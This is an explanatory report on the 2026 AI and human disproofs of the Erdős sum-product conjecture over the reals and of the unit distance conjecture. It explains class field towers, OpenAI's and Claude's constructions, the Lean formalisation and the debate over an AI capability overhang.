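# Claude's Autonomous Disproof of the Sum-Product Conjecture over the Real Numbers

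## What the sum-product conjecture says and the number theory used against it

The sum-product conjecture is the claim that a large finite set of numbers cannot have both few distinct pairwise sums and few distinct pairwise products. On 3 June 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, reported that the company's model Claude, working alone, had disproved the conjecture over the real numbers. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) had already published a human disproof on 27 May, in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*. Both disproofs take their sets from number fields of high degree, which belong to a branch of algebra that earlier work on the problem had hardly used.

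### Sums, products and the exponent 2

For a finite set A of numbers, |A| is the number of elements in A. The sumset A+A is the set of all sums of two elements of A, and the product set AA is the set of all products of two elements. An element may be paired with itself, and repeated values count once. Ten numbers form 55 unordered pairs, counting each number paired with itself, so a set of ten numbers has at most 55 sums and 55 products.

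The set A = {1, 2, ..., 10} is an arithmetic progression, with a constant step between neighbours. It has only 19 distinct sums, the whole numbers from 2 to 20, but 42 distinct products, because repetitions are much rarer in the ten-by-ten multiplication table (12 is both 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, but 49 is only 7 × 7). The powers of two, A = {1, 2, 4, ..., 512}, form a geometric progression, with a constant ratio between neighbours. This set has only 19 distinct products, the powers from 2^0 to 2^18, but 55 distinct sums, because the binary digits of a sum determine which two powers were added.

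For a set of n numbers the ceiling is n(n+1)/2, which is n² up to a factor of about two, and the floor for the sumset is 2n − 1. According to the conjecture, at least one of the two sets always ends up near the ceiling. The exact form, as Cushman (2025), in *A Note on the Sum-Product Problem and the Convex Sumset Problem*, gives it, is this: for every ε > 0 there is a constant c > 0 such that every finite set A of real numbers satisfies

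max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≥ c·|A|^(2−ε).

An equivalent version omits the constant and requires the bound |A|^(2−ε) only when |A| exceeds a threshold that may depend on ε.

The conjecture needs the ε because the bound c·|A|² fails for the set {1, ..., N} when N is large. This set has few sums, and its products are the entries of the N-by-N multiplication table. Erdős asked in 1955 how many of those entries are distinct, and the number becomes a vanishing share of N² as N grows. The table for 10 contains 42 of 55 possible products, the table for 100 contains 2,906 of 5,050, and the table for 1,000 contains just under half. Kevin Ford found the exact order of magnitude in 2008, and the textbook chapter *Sum-Product Problem* gives it as N² divided by (log N)^0.086 and by (log log N)^1.5, up to a constant.

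That loss is much smaller than a counterexample requires. To refute the conjecture, one must find a fixed number c > 0 and arbitrarily large sets A for which both |A+A| and |AA| are at most |A|^(2−c). Mathematicians call such a bound a power saving. With c = 0.01 and a set of 10^10,000 elements, |A+A| and |AA| would each have to be smaller than |A|^2 by a factor of at least 10^100. For a multiplication table of the same size, Ford's formula gives a factor of only about 76.

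Better examples than the multiplication table existed early on. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi built sets A of whole numbers for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products are both at most |A|^(2 − c/log log|A|). This is smaller than |A|^2 by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of log|A|. But the saving in the exponent, c/log log|A|, shrinks to zero as the sets grow, so for any fixed ε > 0, sufficiently large sets of this kind satisfy the conjecture. Erdős and Szemerédi guessed that a saving of this form was the best possible.

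### Fifty years of lower bounds

The conjecture is usually named after Erdős and Szemerédi, who proved the first results about it in 1983. Bloom and colleagues trace it back to a 1976 paper in which Erdős remarked that the question was then eighteen months old. He asked it for whole, real and complex numbers, but was mainly interested in whole numbers. Schildkraut, who wrote the human disproof with three others, points out in the talk *The sum-product conjecture over the reals is false* (2026) that partial results have since been used in harmonic analysis, in the study of expander graphs (sparse but very well connected networks) and in estimates of exponential sums.

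Erdős and Szemerédi proved in 1983 that, for whole numbers, the larger of A+A and AA has at least |A|^(1+c) elements for some small positive c. Mathematicians then measured progress by the largest exponent s for which they could prove that max(|A+A|, |AA|) is at least about |A|^s for every finite set A of reals. The trivial value of s is 1, and the conjectured value was 2. The reference page *Sum-product exponent for the reals* lists most of the steps below, and Quanta Magazine's 2019 article *How a Strange Grid Reveals Hidden Connections Between Simple Numbers* supplies the one by Rudnev, Shkredov and Stevens.

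| Year | Proved by | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Elekes | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 2005 | Solymosi | 14/11 ≈ 1.27273 |
| 2009 | Solymosi | 4/3 ≈ 1.33333 |
| 2015–2016 | Konyagin and Shkredov | ≈ 1.33338, then ≈ 1.33384 |
| 2016 | Rudnev, Shkredov and Stevens | 4/3 + 1/1509 ≈ 1.33400 |
| 2019 | Shakan | ≈ 1.33428 |
| 2022 | Rudnev and Stevens | 4/3 + 2/1167 ≈ 1.33505 |
| 2025 | Bloom | 4/3 + 2/951 ≈ 1.33544 |
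| 2025 | Cushman | 4/3 + 10/4407 ≈ 1.33560 |

Cushman began the work behind the last line during a research programme for undergraduates at Indiana University, and the resulting bound was still the record when the disproofs appeared. In the sixteen years after Solymosi reached 4/3, improvements covered a total of about a third of one per cent of the distance from 4/3 to 2. Until May 2026, nearly everyone took this slow progress as a sign that the methods were too weak rather than that the conjectured exponent of 2 was wrong.

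### Points, lines and rays

György Elekes's 1997 proof set the pattern for most later work. Given a set A of n numbers, the proof uses the |A+A|·|AA| points of the plane whose horizontal coordinate is a sum in A+A and whose vertical coordinate is a product in AA. It also uses the n² lines y = a(x − a′), one for each choice of a and a′ from A. For A = {1, 2, 3}, there are five sums (2 to 6) and six products (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9), which give 30 points, and there are nine lines.

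Each line contains the point (a′ + b, ab) for every b in A, since a(a′ + b − a′) = ab. These points are marked because their coordinates are a sum and a product from A. So each line passes through at least n marked points, and the n² lines together have at least n³ meetings with marked points. By a theorem of Szemerédi and William Trotter, the number of meetings between P points and L lines in the plane is at most a constant times P^(2/3)·L^(2/3), plus smaller terms. Substituting L = n² and P = |A+A|·|AA| and rearranging shows that |A+A|·|AA| is at least a constant times n^(5/2), so the larger of |A+A| and |AA| is at least about n^(5/4).

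József Solymosi's 2009 argument uses the plane differently. Let A consist of n positive numbers, and plot the n² points (a, b) with both coordinates in A. Points with the same ratio b/a lie on one ray from the origin. If A has few distinct products, many points share a ray, because ab = cd is the same equation as a/c = d/b. Suppose for simplicity that there are m rays with r points on each. A standard inequality then shows that m·r² is at least n⁴/|AA|.

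Now add, as vectors, a point on one ray to a point on the next ray round. The result falls in the wedge between the two rays. Different choices of the two points give different results, since the rays point in different directions, and results from different wedges cannot coincide. That makes about m·r² distinct vectors. But both coordinates of each of them are sums of two elements of A, and there are only |A+A|² points of that kind. So |A+A|²·|AA| is at least about n⁴, and the larger of |A+A| and |AA| is at least about n^(4/3). (Real sets have rays of uneven richness, and handling them costs Solymosi a logarithm, which disappears into the ε.)

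Neither proof uses primes, divisibility, factorisation or any other property specific to whole numbers. Elekes's proof relies on the Szemerédi–Trotter bound, which fails over finite number systems, and the textbook chapter notes that any proof of that bound must use the topology of the real plane. Solymosi's proof needs rays to have an order, so that it can refer to the next ray round. These are facts about real numbers, so they also apply to whole numbers. Bloom and colleagues observe that most proofs in the subject are of this sort, and that the bounds therefore hold for any finite set of reals, although Erdős was interested in whole numbers.

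A purely geometric argument that works equally well for every finite set of reals cannot prove anything about whole numbers that is false for reals. The disproof showed that the exponent 2 is false for reals, so such an argument can never establish it for whole numbers, where the conjecture remains open. For decades this generality had looked like an advantage, because one argument settled both cases.

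### Why most experts believed it

*Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026), a half-joking post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes the serious point that mathematicians widely believed the conjecture. Their simplest reason was that the known way to get few sums, starting from an arithmetic progression, conflicts with the known way to get few products, starting from a geometric progression. Kevin Ford told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that the conjecture amounts to asking whether a set can resemble both kinds of progression at once, and that it cannot, "because these are very different objects". A random set resembles neither and has close to the maximum number of sums and of products.

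Theorems also supported the intuition. Gregory Freiman proved that any set whose sumset is only a constant factor larger than the set itself sits inside something like an arithmetic progression. Nets Katz, who had also worked on the problem, described the general expectation in the same article that whenever the sumset is not much larger than the set, "there's an arithmetic progression around". Chang (2004), in *The Erdős-Szemerédi problem on sum set and product set*, proved that if a set A of whole numbers has a product set smaller than a constant times |A|, then its sumset has at least a constant times |A|² elements. The conjecture therefore holds for such sets, even without the ε.

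All of this evidence concerns extreme cases, however. Chang's theorem applies to sets with very few products, but a counterexample could have as many as |A|^1.9. That is still a power saving over |A|^2, and such a set need not resemble a geometric progression. Neither theorem gives much information about sets in this middle range. Freiman's theorem also allows progressions with several dimensions, which turned out to matter. For example, the numbers x + 100y, with x and y running from 1 to 10, form a two-dimensional progression, which still has few sums. For sets of ordinary size in one or two dimensions, additive structure and multiplicative structure remain very different. That changes when the number of dimensions grows with the set, and such sets can be found in number fields.

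According to the same blog post, refuting the conjecture takes only one family of examples, whereas a proof must cover every finite set. This asymmetry should have led some people to look for counterexamples, but the tools that would have found one were not standard in the field.

### Number fields, by way of Q(√2)

A number field is a number system that contains the fractions, has finite dimension over them, and allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A simple example is Q(√2), the set of all numbers a + b√2 where a and b are fractions. Products stay inside the system because √2 times √2 is 2, and so do reciprocals, because 1/(a + b√2) equals (a − b√2)/(a² − 2b²). Two fractions specify each element, so the field has dimension 2 over the fractions, and this dimension is called its degree.

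An embedding places one field inside another while preserving addition and multiplication. Q(√2) has two embeddings into the real numbers, because 2 has two square roots and the field's arithmetic works the same way with either. The first, σ₁, sends a + b√2 to itself, and the second, σ₂, sends it to a − b√2. For example, (1 + √2)(3 − √2) = 1 + 2√2, and the equation remains true when every √2 changes sign, giving (1 − √2)(3 + √2) = 1 − 2√2. A number field of degree d always has d embeddings into the complex numbers, and it is called totally real if all of them map the field into the real numbers. Q(√2) is totally real, but the field generated by the cube root of 2 is not, because two of its three embeddings send that cube root to a non-real number.

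The two embeddings together map a + b√2 to the point (a + b√2, a − b√2) in the plane. The number 1 becomes (1, 1), and √2 becomes roughly (1.41, −1.41). For a totally real field of degree d, the same method maps each number to a point in d-dimensional space.

The algebraic integers play the role in a number field that whole numbers play among the fractions. An algebraic integer is a root of a polynomial with whole coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In Q(√2) these are exactly the numbers a + b√2 with a and b whole. On the number line they come arbitrarily close to each other. For example, the powers of √2 − 1 approach zero: √2 − 1 is about 0.414, its square 3 − 2√2 is about 0.172, and its cube 5√2 − 7 is about 0.071. In the plane they stay apart, because whenever one coordinate of a nonzero algebraic integer is small, the other is large. The number √2 − 1 sits at (0.414, −2.414), and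 3 − 2√2 at (0.172, 5.828).

The product of the two coordinates of a + b√2 is a² − 2b², which is an integer and is zero only when a and b are both zero. So the coordinates of a nonzero algebraic integer have a product of at least 1 in absolute value, and they cannot both be less than 1 in absolute value. The difference of two algebraic integers is also an algebraic integer, so any two distinct ones differ by at least 1 in some coordinate. The points form a lattice, a regular grid whose basic cell is the parallelogram with sides (1, 1) and (√2, −√2).

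The area of that parallelogram is 2√2, about 2.83. The discriminant of a totally real field is the square of this area (in higher degree, of the cell's volume), so for Q(√2) it is 8. A large discriminant means that the algebraic integers lie far apart. Dividing a region's area by the parallelogram's area gives roughly the number of algebraic integers in the region. The square of points with both coordinates between −10 and 10 has area 400, so it should contain about 400/2.83 ≈ 141 algebraic integers, and it actually contains 143.

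A box like this has few distinct sums, which is half of what a counterexample needs. The sum of any two elements has both coordinates between −20 and 20. Only 569 algebraic integers meet that condition, so the 143 elements have at most 569 distinct sums, whereas 143 unrelated numbers could have 10,296. Taking only the first coordinate of each element gives 143 distinct real numbers with equally few sums. These numbers are a slice of a two-dimensional arithmetic progression, although they look scattered on the number line.

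### Units and their logarithms

The multiplicative half of the construction uses units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. The only whole numbers that are units are 1 and −1, which helps explain why whole numbers work poorly in this kind of construction. Q(√2) has infinitely many units. One is 1 + √2, because (1 + √2)(√2 − 1) = 1. Its powers, such as 3 + 2√2, 7 + 5√2 and 17 + 12√2, are also units, and every unit in Q(√2) has the form ±(1 + √2)ⁿ for some integer n, which may be negative or zero.

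The powers of 1 + √2, plotted as points in the plane, spread apart quickly, with coordinates of about (2.41, −0.41), (5.83, 0.17) and (14.07, −0.07). Taking logarithms spaces them evenly. Each unit u then corresponds to the point (log|σ₁(u)|, log|σ₂(u)|), which is about (0.881, −0.881) for 1 + √2, (1.763, −1.763) for its square and (−0.881, 0.881) for its reciprocal. The coordinates add up to zero because the two embeddings of a unit multiply to 1 or −1, so the points lie on a diagonal line, where they form a one-dimensional lattice. By a theorem of Dirichlet, the logarithms of the units in a totally real field of degree d likewise form a lattice of dimension d − 1.

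The regulator measures the size of the basic cell of this second lattice, the unit lattice, as the discriminant does for the first. It equals the cell's volume apart from a factor √d, so a small regulator means many units of limited size. In Q(√2) the regulator is log(1 + √2), about 0.881.

Multiplying units adds their logarithms, so units whose logarithms lie in a box have few distinct products, just as algebraic integers in a box have few distinct sums. For example, Q(√2) has 46 units for which both logarithms lie between −10 and 10, namely plus or minus the powers of 1 + √2 with exponents from −11 to 11. Their products have exponents from −22 to 22, so there are only 90 distinct products, while 46 unrelated numbers can have up to 1,081.

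A single number field therefore contains some sets of algebraic integers with few sums and others with few products. A counterexample has to combine the two kinds into a set that has both few sums and few products. This report later describes how the human authors and Claude each did this, but both constructions have the same number-theoretic requirement, and Q(√2) does not meet it.

But its units are too rare. The 46 units just described have coordinates as large as about 16,200, so they lie in a square reaching to e^10, about 22,000, in each direction. That square contains some 690 million algebraic integers. If logarithms can go up to 100 instead of 10, the number of units rises about tenfold, to 454, while the number of algebraic integers in the corresponding square rises to about 10^87. As the square grows, the number of units becomes a smaller and smaller power of the number of algebraic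 integers, and the exponent tends to zero. In *The Sum-Product Conjecture Holds for Fixed-Field Lattice Product Constructions*, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in October that this scarcity forces sets formed by multiplying a box of algebraic integers by a box of units to obey the conjecture, as long as they all come from one fixed number field, whatever the relative sizes of the boxes.

The solution is to fix the size of the boxes and let the degree d grow. Write Δ for the discriminant and R for the regulator. Bloom and colleagues prove that at least X^d/√Δ algebraic integers have every coordinate between −X and X, and that at least Y^(d−1)/(√d·R) units have every logarithm between −Y and Y. Suppose for now that Δ and R are at most C^d for some constant C. Then, for suitable fixed values of X and Y, both counts grow exponentially in d, so one is a fixed power of the other. For example, if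 there were 5^d units among 1,000^d algebraic integers, the number of units would be the number of algebraic integers raised to the power of about 0.23 in every degree. A power saving requires an exponent like this, which does not shrink as the sets grow.

### Fields of growing degree whose lattices stay dense

The argument now needs totally real fields of arbitrarily high degree d with Δ at most C^d. This condition is naturally expressed through the root discriminant, D = Δ^(1/d). The estimate X^d/√Δ equals (X/√D)^d, so √D acts as a spacing per dimension. If D stays below a constant, a box of fixed size X greater than the square root of that constant holds exponentially many algebraic integers as d increases. If D grows without bound, the estimate no longer guarantees many algebraic integers in a box of fixed size beyond some degree.

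In the obvious fields, the root discriminant grows with the degree. Q(√5) has degree 2 and discriminant 5, so its root discriminant is √5, about 2.2. Adjoining √13 raises the degree to 4 and the root discriminant to √65, about 8.1. Adjoining √17 as well raises the degree to 8 and the root discriminant to √1105, about 33. Adjoining the square root of each new prime p in this way doubles the degree but also multiplies the root discriminant by √p.

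Ramification raises the root discriminant when a number field is enlarged. A prime ramifies in a number field when it has a repeated factor there, as 2 does in Q(√2), where 2 = √2 × √2. The primes that ramify are exactly the prime divisors of the discriminant. The aim is therefore to enlarge a field without further ramification, which is sometimes possible. For example, Q(√65) has degree 2 and discriminant 65, so 5 and 13 already ramify in it. Enlarging it to Q(√5, √13) doubles the degree but adds no ramification, and the root discriminant stays at √65. Such an enlargement is called unramified, and it always leaves the root discriminant unchanged.

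Class field theory, developed in the early twentieth century, shows that every number field has a largest unramified extension whose symmetries commute with one another. Passing to this extension multiplies the degree by the original field's class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. A class field tower is built by repeating this construction on each new field. If unique factorisation holds in one of the fields, its class number is 1 and the tower stops. If the tower never stops, the degrees go to infinity while the root discriminant stays the same as in the first field.

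In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich settled an open question by showing that some towers go on for ever. Their criterion uses group theory, describing the symmetries of the whole tower by generators and relations among them. A finite group whose size is a power of a prime needs more than g²/4 relations if it has g generators. Number theory gives an upper bound on the number of relations. For a variant of their theorem, Bloom and colleagues work through a case with at least five generators and at most one more relation than generators. With g = 5 there are at most six relations, but a finite group would need more than 6.25, so the group is infinite. The fields in this case may ramify at a few fixed odd primes no larger than 23, but the ramification is of a mild type that keeps the root discriminant below the product of those primes.

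The disproofs need a constant C and totally real fields of infinitely many degrees d, each with discriminant at most C^d. Jacques Martinet constructed such fields from class field towers in 1978, 48 years before the first disproof appeared. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna have since shown that C can be as low as 857.57. No separate condition on the units is needed, because the regulator is at most the discriminant in every totally real field of degree 2 or more (for Q(√2), 0.881 against 8), as Bloom and colleagues derive from a classical formula. The regulator is therefore also at most C^d.

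## The unit distance conjecture: OpenAI's disproof and Claude's repeat of it

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane. The proof brought class field towers into this part of mathematics. Bloom and his co-authors applied the idea to sums and products, and the human disproof of the sum-product conjecture appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement. Levent Alpöge at Anthropic gave Claude the unit distance problem within days of the announcement.

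### How many unit distances can n points have?

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by picking a longer distance that occurs very often in it and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1.

Two points with whole-number coordinates lie √65 apart when the squares of their horizontal and vertical gaps add up to 65. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², there are 16 different steps of length √65, counting signs and order, and a large grid contains nearly 8n pairs at that distance. There are this many steps because 65 is 5 × 13, a product of primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps, so 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 allows 32, but it also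 makes the steps longer, and they must fit inside the grid. A grid of n points has room for roughly log n/log log n such primes, which gives about n^(1+c/log log n) pairs, with c close to log 2, or 0.69.

The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. By this formula it is about 1.13 for 10^100 points and 1.07 for 10^10,000 points. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better, which can be made precise in two ways. In the weaker form, n points never have more than n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. In the stronger form, the bound is n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n, which would make the grid optimal apart from the constant.

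The sharper form implies the softer one and is therefore easier to refute. A family of n-point sets with n^(1 + 1/log log log n) unit distances would contradict the sharper form but not the softer one. Refuting the softer form requires a fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, which corresponds to the power saving in the sum-product problem. Erdős offered $300 in 1982, and later $500, for a proof or disproof of the softer form (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, 2026).

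Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved the best known upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), in 1984. Terence Tao explains why it is so hard to improve in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. If a parabola replaces the unit circle in the problem, n^(4/3) is the true answer, so proving a better bound would require using a property of circles that parabolas lack. In 2025 Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann added evidence for Erdős's conjecture by proving that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, n points have at most about n log n unit distances.

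### OpenAI's model and its prompt

OpenAI (2026), in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it software for searching through proof strategies, and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. An AI wrote the problem statement, which OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces. The statement required the model to settle the sharper form, defined what would count as a proof or a disproof, and ruled out partial progress. An AI grading pipeline rated the answer as very probably correct before people at OpenAI read it closely.

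The model proved more than the prompt required. Its theorem refutes both forms of the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances.

### The construction

The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The number 5 factorises among them as (2 + i)(2 − i). These two factors are mirror images, so they have the same length, and their quotient (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 has length 1. Adding this quotient to a point therefore moves the point by distance 1. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 splits into a mirror pair like this, and either factor can go on top of the quotient. Erdős used more and more primes in a single number field, whereas OpenAI's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and uses larger and larger number fields.

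Let L be a totally real field of degree f, and let K consist of the numbers a + bi with a and b in L. For a well-chosen L, each of the t fixed primes splits into f different factors in L, and each of these factors splits into a pair of complex conjugates in K. This gives t·f pairs and 2^(tf) ways to choose one member from each. The number of choices now grows exponentially with the degree f, while the number of primes t stays fixed.

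However, most of the factors are ideals rather than numbers. Number theorists use ideals to restore unique factorisation where it fails for numbers. Ideals fall into finitely many classes, and the number of classes is called the class number, h. The quotient of two ideals from the same class comes from a number. By the pigeonhole principle, at least 2^(tf)/h of the choices lie in one class, and they yield that many different numbers of length 1. If the root discriminant stays bounded, h is at most H^f for some constant H, so there are at least (2^t/H)^f such numbers, which grows exponentially with f as long as 2^t is larger than H.

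The hard part is making 2^t larger than H. A class field tower may stop if t given primes must split completely in every field of it, because each such condition adds relations to the group of symmetries. But the number of relations the Golod–Shafarevich criterion allows grows with the square of the number of generators. The model started from a cubic field in which a large number ℓ of primes ramify. This gave it at least ℓ − 1 generators and allowed t to grow like ℓ², while log H grows only about as fast as ℓ log ℓ, so 2^t exceeds H when ℓ is large enough.

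The points come from a lattice in a space with f complex coordinates, formed by the algebraic integers of K divided by a fixed whole number to allow for the denominators of the new steps. The proof keeps the lattice points whose coordinates all lie in a disc of radius R. Every step has length 1 in each of the f coordinates, so when R is large, steps that leave the region cause only a small loss per coordinate. By an averaging argument, this estimate holds for some shifted copy of the lattice. Keeping only the first coordinate of each point then gives n different points in the plane. For constants B and γ > 0, n is at most e^(Bf), and a point has on average at least e^(γf/2) others at distance 1, so this average is at least a fixed positive power of n.

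The original answer gave no value for δ. A worked example by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and by July the record listed on What's new was 0.0358. The 1984 upper bound allows values of δ up to 1/3.

### Checking and judging the result

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers, and Litt was soon convinced. He and eight others (Alon, Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood) then published their own complete proof, which is only a few pages long and simpler than the model's. Sawin had noticed that a single split prime, used to high powers, can replace the t different primes. Their example uses the prime 101, with ramification only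 at 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17.

Sawin also explains why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed field and let the set of points grow. Every such field gives Erdős's bound again, whatever its degree, so this calculation gave no reason to try a sequence of fields. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase as well, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

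The nine draw different conclusions about AI from the result. Shankar read the model's reasoning and concluded that current models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through. Bloom was surprised that AI had settled a problem of this standing. He was less surprised once he learned that the answer was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, because number theory is more relevant to such problems than people had suspected. He adds that some in the field may be a little disappointed, since the proof brings no powerful new geometric tools. Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine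 reaching a counterexample by trying many things. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

By August, the dispute had not damaged the result's reputation. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

### Alpöge's harness

Anthropic employees reported that Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. The model ran inside a harness, which is software that gives a model a problem, runs several copies of the model, passes results between them and has proofs checked. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, the Anthropic team had built the harness after AI solved Erdős problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another.

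The harness first gives the problem to several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with access to Mythos. Each instance develops its own approach in isolation, so that an attractive early idea in one cannot influence the others. One instance then summarises these approaches and passes the summary to further instances, which again work independently. OpenAI's model, by contrast, produced its proof in a single answer.

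The Decoder's description leaves out the refereeing stage, how many instances ran, how many succeeded, and the wording of the prompt. The wording matters most, because a request for a counterexample would have indicated that the conjecture was false.

### Claude's proof

Anthropic released one proof from these runs, written up by another of its models, Opus 4.7. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* gets its steps of length 1 from units and has no counterpart to the t chosen primes in OpenAI's proof.

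OpenAI's model had also considered units. According to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, it dropped the idea for fields built by adding i to a totally real field, because such fields contain only finitely many units of length 1. Claude's proof avoids this obstacle by starting from a field that is only partly real.

A small example shows how this helps. Let a = 1 − √2, about −0.414, and b = √(1 + 2√2), about 1.957. Both are algebraic integers, and a² + b² = 4, so a step of a/2 horizontally and b/2 vertically has length 1. Changing the sign of √2 throughout turns a into 2.414 and b into the imaginary number 1.352i, but their squares still add up to 4. In a totally real field, every embedding would keep a and b between −2 and 2, and only finitely many pairs of algebraic integers in the field satisfy that bound. Allowing imaginary values removes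 this limit, and here every whole multiple of the step's angle gives another solution.

The proof therefore requires fields of growing degree and bounded root discriminant that have many non-real embeddings. It uses D = 3·5·7·11·13·17·19·23 = 111,546,435. The field Q(√D) has discriminant 4D and an infinite class field tower, and the proof adjoins the fourth root of D to every field in the tower. Since √D is positive under one embedding of Q(√D) and negative under the other, its square root is real in half of the embeddings of each enlarged field and imaginary in the rest. The root discriminant stays bounded. In an enlarged field of degree d, the steps of length 1 form a group with d/4 independent generators.

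This device replaces the hardest part of OpenAI's argument. Claude's proof doesn't need to force chosen primes to split all the way up a tower, and it doesn't use the pigeonhole argument with ideal classes or the averaging over shifted lattices. It does have to show that the units are not too thinly spread, which takes a page or two of work with regulators. The proof uses fewer ideas than OpenAI's, but the document is 13 pages long, while the original answer from OpenAI's model was about three.

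The theorem is weaker than OpenAI's. It gives infinitely many n for which some n points have at least n^(1+c·log log log n/log log n) unit distances. Because log log log n grows without limit, the exponent eventually exceeds 1 + C/log log n for every constant C, which disproves the sharper form of the conjecture. But the exponent still tends to 1, so the theorem does not disprove the softer form, which is the one with the prize. With c = 1/192, the value the proof guarantees, the new bound overtakes Erdős's grid only for enormous n, when log log log n exceeds about 133.

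Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, which is a fair description of the theorem, but the shortfall comes from one choice of parameter. The proof uses algebraic integers whose coordinates have size at most M, and sets M = d². Its lemmas also work for a fixed M. If M is fixed and large enough, the average number of unit distances per point still grows exponentially in d, while n also grows only exponentially, so the exponent of n exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. A small change to the released argument therefore also refutes the softer form of the conjecture. According to The Decoder, Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution too.

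### The one-page version in Lean

A still more elementary disproof of the sharper form fits on one page and avoids class field towers. It uses fields generated by i and the square roots of more and more primes. The root discriminants of these fields grow with the degree, but slowly enough for the proof to work if the number of split primes grows too. Tao writes on What's new that Erdős fixes the degree and increases the number of primes, OpenAI's model fixes the number of primes and increases the degree, and this version increases both. With the best parameters, the exponent is 1 + c/log log log n, which is larger than in the 13-page proof but still tends to 1. Using class field towers in this argument recovers OpenAI's full theorem.

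Tao credits the construction to the use of Mythos, while Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* attributes the one-page text to Alpöge. Neither distinguishes the model's contribution from the mathematician's.

A computer has completely checked this version in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a small trusted program, the kernel, can verify every step. On 11 June 2026, in one working day, Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated the proof into Lean, with a single Claude Code session directing the work. The formal theorem is that for every C > 0 and every N, some set of n ≥ N points has more than n^(1+C/log log n) unit distances. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps. A separate project, Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, runs the proof through the kernel again and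 leaves a sceptic only one short file to read, which contains the statement of the theorem.

This leaves no reasonable doubt that the sharper form is false. It does not cover the softer form, which Morrison had set as a separate Lean challenge in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. That challenge was still open in June. It also does not check the 13-page proof, which uses a different argument, and no check of the mathematics could show how much help Claude had.

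### An overhang, or the benefit of hindsight?

Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that Mythos solves the problem with a "cute, simple proof", and took this as a sign of "serious overhang" in mathematical discovery by AI. An overhang here means ability that existing models have but nobody has yet used. On this view, models had been able to disprove the conjecture for some time before anyone asked them to.

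But knowing what to ask was easier in late May than in April. Bloom writes that to find the counterexample, a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, really try to disprove it, believe that other number fields could help, and know enough class field theory to finish. Anyone who posed the problem again after 20 May already knew that it was a good choice among the hundreds of open Erdős problems and that an attempt to disprove it could succeed.

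Gowers suggests a way to measure the value of such knowledge. If an expert who is given a string of hints k bits long then needs time t to complete the proof, the difficulty of the proof is the smallest possible value of 2^k + t. The hint "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit. Gowers argues that it should count for more here, because nearly everyone expected the conjecture to be true and he had never thought of trying to disprove it. His next hint is to generalise the best known construction. The hint after that, which came from Sawin, is to use number fields of increasing degree with prime ideals of bounded size. Claude's proof depends on the increasing degree as much as OpenAI's does.

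A prompt can help a model even if it contains no mathematical hints. Quanta Magazine reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on Erdős problems when they told it that the answer was unknown, so they learned to make the problems sound easier than they were.

Wood applies the same reasoning to people. She believes that if someone had assembled the nine mathematicians a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to ask. If she is right, there was an overhang among human experts too, and Douglas's observation does not set Claude apart from them. Wood adds that a published success doesn't show how often AI has offered wrong proofs. There is no public success rate for Claude's run either.

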